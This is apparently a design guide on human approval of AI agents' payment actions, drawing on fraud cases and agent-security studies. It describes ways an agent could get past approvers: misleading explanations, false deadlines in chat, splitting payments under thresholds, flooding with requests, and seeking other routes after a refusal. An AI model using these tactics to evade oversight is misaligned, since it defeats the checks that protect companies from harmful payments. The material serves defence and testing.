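The method can fail, as it did in the second chipTAN case, where the tradesman's wife typed in every account number herself but the fraudster had dictated them. Entering a number is useful only if it comes from a source the approver chose independently. If the approver copies 9032 from the agent's chat, the numbers will match even if the account is the wrong one, so the gateway should also require the approver to enter whom they called and on which phone number. An approver in a hurry could invent the answers, but that is harder than pressing "Approve".

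### Hide the explanation

An approval screen can keep the agent's explanation collapsed so that it influences the decision less. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this mainly helped the approver who believed the agent.

The chipTAN frauds suggest that hiding the explanation isn't enough. The device's screen showed no explanation, but the fraudsters supplied one through a browser window and by telephone. An accounts agent could do the same by writing in the company chat, "You'll get a warning about the new account. I've checked it, please approve before five." To prevent this, the company would have to stop the agent from contacting the approver about a pending request, which may be impractical if they work together all day.

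Hiding the explanation permanently can also block honest requests. If a supplier has changed banks, the approver sees only a payment to an unfamiliar account and may refuse it. It seems better to show the approver the explanation only after the independent check is complete, so that a false deadline is less likely to prevent the call.

### Impose a delay

A delay reduces the pressure that fraudsters create with deadlines and gives the supplier time to reply. The gateway might hold any first payment to a changed account until the next working day, although the company would owe the penalty if the deadline is genuine.

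Time alone doesn't make people recognise a lie, though. In the second chipTAN case, a night passed between the two calls, and the tradesman's wife followed the caller's instructions again on Sunday. Some victims of investment scams believe the story for years. A delay helps when somebody uses it, for example to call the supplier or send a notice to the contact address on file. Frontier Economics' evaluation also left out Britain's legislation on delayed payments, so it doesn't measure that legislation's effect.

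Delaying changes to safeguards may be more valuable than delaying payments. The tradesman's account had a daily limit of 10,000 euros until his wife unknowingly helped the fraudsters raise it. If the increase had taken effect only after the weekend, the fraudsters could have taken at most 20,000 euros over the two days.

The company can avoid most of the cost by treating the change of bank as a separate action and checking the new account when the supplier announces it, before an invoice is due. The penalty then no longer affects the decision, and later payments to 9032 can go through normally. This makes the initial check more important. European banks let customers put payees on a trusted list and then pay them without further strong authentication. The EBA and ECB found a higher fraud rate for these payments than for credit transfers overall.

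### Evidence of origin and evidence of truth

Digital signatures can replace some telephone calls, but many of them establish only where a statement came from. Here is what different kinds of evidence would prove about the supplier payment:

| Evidence | What it proves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail signed by the supplier's mail server | The message passed through the supplier's mail system | Whether an intruder wrote it |
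| Gateway's signed log of what the agent read | The agent received that e-mail | Whether anything in the e-mail is true |
| Invoice signed with the supplier's key | Someone with that key issued the invoice | Whether the goods arrived |
| Signed result of the bank's name check | The bank found a match for the name it received | Whether the supplier wants to be paid there |
| Contract signed by both companies | They agreed to the penalty clause | Whether the clause applies to this invoice |
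| Change of bank signed with a key that an authorised officer enrolled when the contract began | The officer's key approved the new account | Whether someone stole or misused the key |

The last two rows come closest to proving that a statement is true, because the signers have the power to decide the matter. A penalty clause exists because two companies agreed to it. Likewise, a supplier can decide where it is paid, so a genuine instruction from an authorised officer makes 9032 the right account. Burrows and colleagues would say that the officer has jurisdiction over the statement.

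A supplier's signature does not prove delivery, however, because the supplier can sign a statement that it delivered the goods even if it didn't. The company needs a record from its own staff, and even that may be mistaken. A signature from the accounts agent proves even less, since the agent is not an authority on the supplier's bank, the delivery or the contract.

A company that regularly pays large invoices could ask its main suppliers to enrol a key for signing changes to their bank details. The gateway would accept a change only if that key had signed the full new account number. Smaller suppliers may not want the trouble, and the company would need a secure way to replace lost keys, or an impostor could enrol a new one by e-mail.

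### When checking is costly or impossible

Explanations help people catch mistakes, which is a reasonable objection to hiding them. If the agent writes that the supplier changed banks after a merger, an approver who knows there was no merger can tell that the explanation is false. In the study by Li and colleagues, people who judged the agent's output inconsistent with what they expected were more than three times as likely to perceive an attack. This is only a correlation, and suspicion may have made them see inconsistencies, but it is a good reason to keep the explanation available. Approvers can get most of this benefit by reading the explanation after the independent check.

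The cost of checking is a stronger objection when a company applies the same procedure to everything. If an employee whose time costs 60 euros an hour spends 15 minutes calling the supplier, the check costs 15 euros. For a 48,600-euro payment, the call is worth making when the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 3,200, assuming the call would catch the fraud and the bank couldn't recover the money. The chance is probably well above that for a first payment to a changed account. It may not be for a monthly payment to the account the company has used for years, and calling about a thousand such invoices would take 250 hours.

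Sometimes an agent's reason is a prediction. It may want to delete files because "nobody will need them", or pay extra for fast delivery because "the customer seems about to leave". Access logs can show that nobody has opened the files recently, and a salesperson can call the customer, but neither can confirm the prediction. The approver can ask whether the action would be acceptable if the prediction were wrong. The company could archive the files for 90 days instead of deleting them, and limit what it will pay for faster delivery. If the action can't be reversed or limited, the approver should decide as if the agent had given no reason.

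## Decide which actions need approval, and from how many people

Checking a supplier's account by phone takes about 15 minutes, so a company can do it only for some requests. If it also asks people to click "approve" for every other request, they will probably stop reading the requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment in the same announcement provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

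Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Claude Code's classifier, a language model that reviews commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The prompts showed the actual command, so testers had an easier task than an approver who has just read a forged e-mail.

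Anthropic makes the classifier and published these results when it made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code or money of their own at risk. The announcement doesn't include the number of harmless commands either side refused in this test, even though a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

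The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in employees' sessions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A payment classifier could similarly treat "pay whatever is due this week" as consent to pay account 9032.

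People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. But the session took only about 11 minutes, and the descriptions were in plain language. More than a third of the actions also exceeded the user's request, whereas an approver in an accounts department may see a harmful request once a week.

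### Habituation and rarity

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of this research, cites a study in which attention to a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar effect in brain imaging, where the brain's response to an image weakens as the image repeats.

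Something similar may happen to people who review agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. The agents may have improved over the seven months studied, in which case some of the extra approvals were reasonable. But approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

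A separate problem is that people often miss rare targets, even when they are trying hard. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. One likely cause is that searchers' minds wander, which *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied in 60 people.

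*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe's group later tried. Making people respond more slowly didn't help. Mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback was the only remedy that improved detection, and it also produced more false alarms.

The exact miss rates from these experiments don't carry over to payment approval, because approvers read requests rather than search pictures. But harmful requests are probably rarer than the targets in the experiments, and an approver who has seen hundreds of good payments has good reason to expect the next one to be good too.

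### Two thousand requests a month

Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 requests a month, of which four are harmful. That is 0.2%, lower than the rate of cancers in breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four per 1,000 women. The table applies Anthropic's two catch rates to these requests, then assumes that rules or a classifier leave only 40 for a person:

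| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught per month | Missed per month | Missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews all 2,000 and catches 13.6% | 0.54 | 3.46 | 41 or 42 |
| A classifier reviews all 2,000 and blocks 89% | 3.56 | 0.44 | About 5 |
| A person reviews 40, including all four harmful ones, and still catches 13.6% | 0.54 | 3.46 | 41 or 42 |
| A person reviews the same 40 and catches 80% | 3.20 | 0.80 | About 10 |
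| The selection lets 11% of harmful requests through unreviewed, and the person catches 80% of the rest | 2.85 | 1.15 | About 14 |

The 80% is an assumption, and the other rates come from programming, not payments. Many dangerous commands look dangerous, but the payment to 9032 looks like any other payment unless the reviewer knows the account on file. A real company's figures could differ greatly.

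Still, as the third row illustrates, cutting 2,000 requests to 40 achieves nothing if the person keeps clicking "approve". A classifier that sends that person every suspicious request may then do worse than one that blocks those requests.

Approvers would probably take more care with 40 requests a month than with 2,000, because one in ten would be harmful instead of one in 500 and they would have more time for each. Ten hours of work a month allows 18 seconds for each of 2,000 requests, or 15 minutes for each of 40, which is long enough to call a supplier.

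Yan's results suggest that people don't automatically take more care when they get fewer prompts. In one group, a model handled the routine actions and left people ten decisions instead of 18. The model referred all seven actions that went too far to people, yet they blocked only 53.9% of them, slightly fewer than the group that decided everything. The session was probably too short for that group to tire, so the comparison is weak evidence about a whole working month. But it suggests that the time saved has to go into a specific check, such as the telephone call.

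Automated blocking has a drawback too, because it can stop harmless requests. If a classifier blocked 0.4% of the 1,996 harmless requests each month, it would stop about eight of them, along with three or four harmful ones. Someone would have to separate the harmless requests from the harmful ones, or some suppliers would get their money late.

### Choosing the requests that reach a person

When there are too many prompts, people turn them off. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without asking them, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain the command's effect. (Some reports involved both problems.)

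*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to reduce the number of prompts. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of safe ones, and sends the remainder to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For the accounts agent, the lists might look like this:

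| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Allow | It changes nothing |
| Pay 1,200 euros to a supplier's account on file, within the monthly limit | Allow | The amount is small and the account is known |
| Pay 30,000 euros to an account on file | One person | A mistake would be expensive |
| Make a first payment to any account | One person, after an independent check | Most redirected payments need a new account |
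| Move old files to an archive for 90 days | Allow | Someone can restore them |
| Permanently delete financial records | One person | Nobody can restore them |
| Raise a spending limit or add an approver's key | Two people | The change weakens every later check |
| Send the supplier list outside the company | Block | The agent has no reason to do it |

Reversibility deserves the most weight, but it is easy to misjudge. A bank may be able to recall a transfer within minutes but not an hour later. An archive protects deleted files only if the agent can't empty it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts when deadlines were close. The study suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

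*Size* should include more than money. An e-mail to 4,000 customers can do more harm than a 500-euro payment, although sending it costs nothing.

*New recipients* matter even when the amount is small, because a fraudster may test an account with 10 euros before asking for 48,600. The gateway should treat an account as new until someone has checked it, no matter how many small payments it has received.

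*Changes of permission* can be the most dangerous requests, although they move no money. Anthropic's default block rules cover several, including turning off logs, installing new access keys and changing the agent's own permission settings. A designer can find more by asking what each request would let the agent do that it can't do now.

*Running totals* are necessary because an agent can split a large action into small ones. If payments under 5,000 euros need no approval, an agent can move 48,600 euros without approval by making ten payments of 4,860. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this kind of splitting always worked when their gateway, ASU, had no running total, and never worked when it had one.

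ASU's default policy requires a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes. An agent that stayed just below the dollar limit all day could send nearly 28,800 dollars to accounts it had paid before. A company therefore also needs daily and monthly limits. These should apply to all its agents combined, because otherwise two agents could each spend the full allowance.

An agent's claim that a user requested an action shouldn't exempt that action from approval. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' scenarios, that claim was enough to get a false entry written to memory without anyone seeing it.

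The company should make these decisions instead of leaving them to each user. One group in Yan's study could set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that reached them, and blocked less than either of the other groups.

Limiting what the agent can access also reduces the number of approval requests. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) cite Anthropic's report that a sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files and network connections, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. They note that this works only if someone configures the sandbox correctly.

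It may also help to ask for approval when the approver has something to decide. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, though some of the plan rejections are surely matters of taste. An approver who sees Monday's invoices together, with the changed bank account at the top, may take more interest than one who receives 60 separate requests.

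### Exemptions in European payment rules

European regulators faced the same choice when they required strong authentication for payments, since nobody wants to authenticate every bus fare. Lexaris' *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389*, a copy of the rules, lists the exemptions. Several have a close equivalent for agents:

| Exemption from strong authentication | Main conditions | Equivalent for an approval gateway |
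|---|---|---|
| Small online payments | Up to 30 euros each, with either a running total of 100 euros or a limit of five in a row | Combine every size threshold with a running total |
| Recurring payments | Same amount and payee, with authentication for the first | Approve the rent once, and ask again if it changes |
| Trusted payees | Authentication when the customer adds the payee to a list | Check a supplier's account before the first invoice |
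| Transfers between a customer's own accounts | Both accounts at the same bank | Allow internal transfers, except from accounts that hold clients' money |

The EBA's *Currency conversion of the EUR thresholds contained in the RTS* notes a similar exemption for contactless card payments of up to 50 euros each, with a cap on the total. The new EU payment law keeps strong authentication and, according to the lawyers Zammit and Savona, clarifies when the exemptions apply.

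The small-payment exemption is a good model because, unlike the trusted-payee exemption, it limits the loss from a mistake. A thief who exploited it could take less than 200 euros before the bank asked for authentication again.

Another exemption lets businesses use dedicated corporate payment systems without strong authentication if the authorities consider those systems equally secure. A company that pays suppliers this way can't assume that the bank will ask a person to confirm each payment, so the company's own gateway may be the only place where a person has to confirm it.

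### Flooding the approver

An agent can also deliberately tire an approver with repeated requests, as the attacker did to the Uber contractor. Kodathala and colleagues tested seven agent tools and found that none limited the number of approval requests within a run. In the five with a built-in way to pause for approval, an agent could raise 20 requests in a single turn.

ASU allows one pending request per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. In tests with a simulated approver who sometimes missed details, flooding succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with these limits and every time without them.

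The limits help so little because, if an approver wrongly accepts 20% of harmful requests, an agent with three tries gets at least one through 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Locking the agent out after the first refusal would reduce this to 20%, but it would also stop an honest agent whenever an approver corrected a small mistake. A gateway could instead make the lockout depend on the action, so that one refusal of a new account blocks every request to pay it until a second person has reviewed it.

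The lockout should also stop the agent from attempting the task by other routes. Agents often look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. That may suit a programmer who wants to know why the agent is stuck. For payments, it would be safer to stop the run, because repeated blocks are a sign that something is wrong, and the person taking over may approve actions the classifier would have blocked.

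Kodathala and colleagues also compared approval policies, using simulated approvers who became more likely to approve with each prompt in a session of ten tasks:

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 62% |
| Ask about everything | 35% |
| Ask only about amounts and new payees | 31% |

The selective policy was only slightly better than asking about everything, and it failed for a different reason. Of its 31 percent failure rate, 25 points came from actions it allowed without asking, such as those involving neither money nor a new payee, and only six came from bad approvals. Asking less helped the simulated approvers concentrate, but the rules let too many harmful actions skip approval. The researchers assumed the rate at which approvers tire, and other rates change the ranking, so a company can't use these figures to choose a policy. They do suggest checking the actions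 allowed without approval before blaming the approver.

### When to require two people

A second approver can greatly reduce the number of harmful requests that get through if the two people's mistakes are independent. If each person misses 20% of harmful requests, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The figure is higher when both see the same false screen or believe the same forged e-mail, because they then make the same mistake.

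Suppose a shared deception fools everyone in 10% of cases, and each person still misses 20% overall. In the other 90% of cases, each must then miss about 11%, since 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111 = 0.20. Both miss a harmful request in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111², or about 11%, of cases:

| Number of approvers | All miss, if mistakes are independent | All miss, if a shared deception fools everyone 10% of the time |
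|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 11% |
| Three | 0.8% | 10% |

A third approver adds almost no protection when all the approvers see the same false information, as Bybit's three signers did. Approvers should instead work from different information. For the payment to 9032, one person could call the supplier while the other checks the new account with the bank. Neither should see the other's decision until both have finished.

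A second reviewer also has to pay attention. In the visual-search experiments, two people working together did no better than one, perhaps because each relied on the other. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A few rules make it harder for the two approvals to become one:

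- The gateway chooses the second person. An agent that could choose would pick whoever approves fastest.
- Each approver uses their own device and key, and both sign the same action record.
- Either person can stop the action, and nobody may ask a third person to outvote them.
- Neither approver gains from the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this separation because someone who benefits from an agent's output has a reason not to intervene.

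Two-person approval also slows legitimate work. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, about 10% will fail to get both signatures. Two-person approval is therefore best reserved for actions where one mistake would be very damaging, such as a large first payment to a changed account, or would weaken later checks, such as replacing an approver's key.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used to select job applicants and assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only pays suppliers is probably not "high-risk" under the Act.

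The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. A company that showed its staff 2,000 prompts a month might even struggle to argue that they could oversee the system effectively. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

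These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amending law (published on EUR-Lex) applies them from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The payment rules on strong authentication already apply.

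### Should automated review replace people?

The case for replacing most prompts with automated review is strong. The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. Language models also did well as approvers in Kodathala and colleagues' tests once they could see the full action. Without automated review, there may be no review at all, because many programmers turn their prompts off.

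Outside tests are also favourable, though less clearly than they first appear. Trajectory Labs, an independent evaluator, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with planted instructions, and none succeeded while automated review was on. But with all permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, built attacks to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

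Others argue that a person must always decide certain actions, and Microsoft's approval design, ADR 0030, follows this principle. One reason is that an attacker can test tricks on a widely used classifier until one works, then use it on every company that relies on that classifier. Another is that a classifier can't phone the supplier to check a request. Anthropic's classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has opened, which protects it from false reasons but also leaves it unable to check true ones. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and said in an earlier post that automated review is no substitute for careful human review of such systems.

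A human who approves 97% of requests provides little protection, even if the rules strictly require human approval. Requiring approval for every payment could make the company less safe if it leaves reviewers with too little attention for the few dangerous ones.

The two positions conflict less if automated review has different powers for different actions. It can allow or block routine requests within fixed limits, but for a short list of other actions, such as paying an account whose details have changed or permanently deleting records, it should only be able to block. Suppose four harmful requests a month all fell on that list. A classifier that blocked 89% of them and a person who independently caught 80% of the rest would together miss about one a year. A convincing forged e-mail could fool both, so the true number would probably be higher.

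The gateway has to enforce the list of actions that need approval, and no agent, classifier or single employee should be able to remove actions from it. The list also has to stay short. If approvers refuse almost no requests of a certain kind for months, and their independent checks find nothing wrong, the company should consider moving those requests to automated review. Approvers then have more time for checks such as calling a supplier when its account changes.

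## Test the approval step before relying on it

A company can answer some questions about its approval step by mathematical proof, and others by attacking a test copy of the gateway. But it has to measure how often its approvers miss harmful requests, which takes more tests than a small accounts department can easily run.

### What the proof of ASU covers

A formal proof covers every sequence of messages an attacker could send within a simplified model of the system, whereas testing covers only the particular attacks tried. Kodathala and colleagues analysed their gateway, ASU, with Tamarin, a program that either finds an attack in such a model or proves that none exists. In their model, the agent has the powers of Dolev and Yao's saboteur and can use them across any number of sessions.

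The researchers checked 53 statements, called lemmas, across seven models, and every result was the one they expected. Most of the models were of deliberately weaker designs, and for some lemmas the expected result was an attack, so the 53 results aren't all proofs that ASU is secure. For example, when they removed the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use guarantee failed. These failures show that the model can expose a flaw. The researchers also proved that approved actions can go through, because a gateway that blocked every payment would still pass every safety lemma.

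ASU's main guarantees depend on three assumptions. The researchers removed them one at a time, and Tamarin found an attack in each case:

| Assumption | Attack without it | What still holds | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approver decides from the gateway's fields, not the agent's explanation | The agent misdescribes the payment, and the approver agrees | The signature covers the real payment, and works once | People |
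| Only the approver can enrol their first key | The agent enrols its own key and approves its own requests | Each approval works once | Operations |
| The approval page shows the action that the device signs | The page shows one payment and gets a signature for another | The signature covers the real payment, and works once | Operations |

Open enrolment does the most damage, because a signature is then no longer evidence that the approver's device was involved.

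No proof can show that any of these assumptions holds. A company can check the two operational ones by trying to enrol a false key and by reviewing who can change the approval page. It is harder to check whether approvers read the fields, because this varies from person to person and probably over the course of the week.

The proof is also limited to ASU's design and doesn't cover its roughly 5,600 lines of Python. The model leaves out expiry times, so a programming error could let an unused approval take effect a week after it should have expired without contradicting any lemma. An ordinary software test, rather than Tamarin, checks that different actions produce different screens.

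### Plant requests that approvers should refuse

To measure how well approvers catch attacks, the gateway can occasionally insert a harmless fake attack into their normal work. It might take a real invoice from last year and change two digits of the supplier's account number. If the approver signs, the gateway cancels the approval and shows them what they missed.

Such a test needs some care in its design:

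- The gateway must never send a planted payment to the bank, whatever the approver decides.
- The agent must not know which requests are tests. Otherwise it could warn the approver, or pass off a real attack as a test.
- An approver who follows the rules will call the supplier. The company therefore needs a supplier that has agreed to take part, or an invented one whose telephone a colleague answers.
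- Some planted requests should be unusual but legitimate, such as a change of bank that the supplier will confirm. Without them, an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners this way. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, and screeners learn at once whether they caught it. It is meant to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance.

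The best evidence that planted images measure screeners' ability to find real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on planted images were also more likely to find the real items. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images, so a screener's score on planted images is likely to overstate how many real threats they would catch.

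One reason is that planted images can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged 34% of them to be artificial or implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. However, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimated that visual flaws raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out the easy bags, those with little clutter, lowered the rate by about ten points.

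An accounts department would easily notice a 90,000-euro payment to a company nobody has heard of. A competent fraudster is more likely to swap two digits in a familiar supplier's account number. Kodathala and colleagues' language models also did worst on plausible substitutes of this kind.

Planted tests also become less useful over time. As detection rates rose at the airport, the number of images needed to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones with the minimum acceptable reliability rose from 93 to 189 every six months. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when average detection nears 90%. A company should also retire planted requests that everyone catches, and avoid giveaways such as round amounts or a fixed day of the month.

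They also warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted threat. An approver might make the opposite mistake and refuse a fraudulent request without reporting it, thinking it was probably a test. Approvers should therefore report every suspicious request in the same way.

All the screeners in the study saw planted images, so the study can't show whether the images made anyone more vigilant. Phishing exercises provide better evidence on that question.

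### Do exercises make people more careful?

In a phishing exercise, a company sends its staff a fake phishing e-mail and shows a training page to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Each employee received one fake message a month for eight months. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page.

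Training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of message had a far larger effect: 1.8% of people failed when it was a password notice, compared with 30.8% when it was about a supposed change in holiday policy. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven messages.

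Other results are mixed. According to Ho and colleagues, an earlier trial at another large organisation found that trained staff did worse than untrained staff. The same research group later reported a small benefit from training in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), but e-mails that only warned of consequences worked as well as training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a 12-month programme of more than 13,000 fake messages in which nobody received the same one twice. If those messages differed as much as the ones in San Diego, any change in the failure rate could come partly from easier or harder messages.

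Phishing exercises may backfire for the people who fail them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 exercises at a university, with 192,840 messages sent to 19,341 staff. People who clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because nothing bad had happened. Pages that explained how to report a suspicious message largely removed the effect. The study was not randomised, so its estimates depend on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences.

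Planted requests are therefore better justified as a measurement than as training. After an approver misses one, the gateway should show a specific instruction, such as "hold the payment and call the number in the contract", and have the approver carry it out. An approver who keeps missing tests probably needs fewer requests, better information on the screen or different duties, since another training page is unlikely to help much.

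### Consent and workload

Approvers should know that the company plants test requests, but not when. UC San Diego Health followed this rule and assured staff that the results would not affect their employment. Airports are stricter. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their results.

Penalizing approvers for low test scores would be hard to justify. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard of reliability when a score has consequences for an individual, and meeting it required an average of 214 planted images per screener every six months. An approver who handles 40 real requests a month will never see that many tests in six months. The company should use the results to find faults in the approval step, and agree with staff beforehand who can see individual scores.

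Five planted requests a month, at 15 minutes each for a proper check, would also add an hour and a quarter to that approver's ten hours. They would make up 11% of the requests the approver sees, far above the 2.9% at the airport. Frequent tests may keep people alert, but then the company is measuring approvers who expect to be tested, and it can't assume they will perform as well after the tests stop. At the airport's rate, 60 tests would take more than four years.

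### How many planted requests are enough

Suppose an approver refuses all 60 planted requests. Their true miss rate could still be above zero, since a person who misses 2% of harmful requests has about a 30% chance of getting through 60 without a miss. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% upper bound, which is the miss rate at which a perfect result would have had only a 5% chance of happening. If *p* is the miss rate and *n* the number of tests, the bound is the value of *p* that solves:

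(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 60 tests, *p* is 4.9%. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of tests, which gives 5% for 60 tests and 1% for 300. The table includes some less fortunate results:

| Planted requests | Missed | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |

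A single miss is costly. To show a rate below 1% after one miss, the company would need 473 tests instead of about 300.

If four harmful requests reach approvers each month, approvers who miss 5% of them will let through two or three a year, and those who miss 1% will let through about one every two years. At five tests a month, one approver would need five years to complete 300 tests, and by then the software and the frauds would have changed. For most companies, a realistic goal is to bound the miss rate at about 5%, so they also need to limit how much damage one mistake can do.

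Several approvers can reach 60 tests faster by pooling their results, but the average can hide an approver who performs poorly. Someone who misses 20% of harmful requests still has about an 11% chance of passing ten tests in a row.

The calculation also assumes that planted requests are as hard to spot as real attacks. If approvers catch 60 crude fakes, the 4.9% bound applies to crude fakes, not to a forged request to change bank details, sent from a supplier's real mailbox.

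### Why a low refusal rate proves nothing

Companies already have the data to calculate what share of requests their approvers refuse. A low share might mean that the agents behave well, or that the approvers have stopped reading the requests.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes of a screening decision, depending on whether a threat is present and whether the screener reports one. A refusal rate counts correct refusals and false alarms together. Suppose two approvers each receive 2,000 requests, four of them harmful. One refuses only the four harmful requests, while the other approves those and refuses four harmless ones because of spelling mistakes. Both have a refusal rate of 0.2%, and the gateway's log can't show which approver stopped the harmful requests.

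A high refusal rate doesn't show that the approval step works either, because the agent may be making poor requests or the approver may be refusing anything unfamiliar. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but the company can measure the catch rate and the false refusal rate only by using requests whose correct answer it already knows.

### A list for auditors

An auditor should check the technical properties before testing people, because even a perfectly attentive approver offers no protection if the gateway can later pay a different account from the one approved. The order below also puts the cheaper tests first. The auditor should run all of them on a test copy of the system, with the company's permission.

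| Property | Evidence to obtain | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Binding | Change each field of an approved action in turn, including the account, currency and extra recipients | The changed action runs |
| 2. Display | Submit pairs of different actions and compare the screens, then list who can change the page's code | Two actions look the same, or one person can change the page alone |
| 3. Channel | Try to read and answer a request using everything the agent can reach | The agent's access opens the approval page, or an inbox that receives codes |
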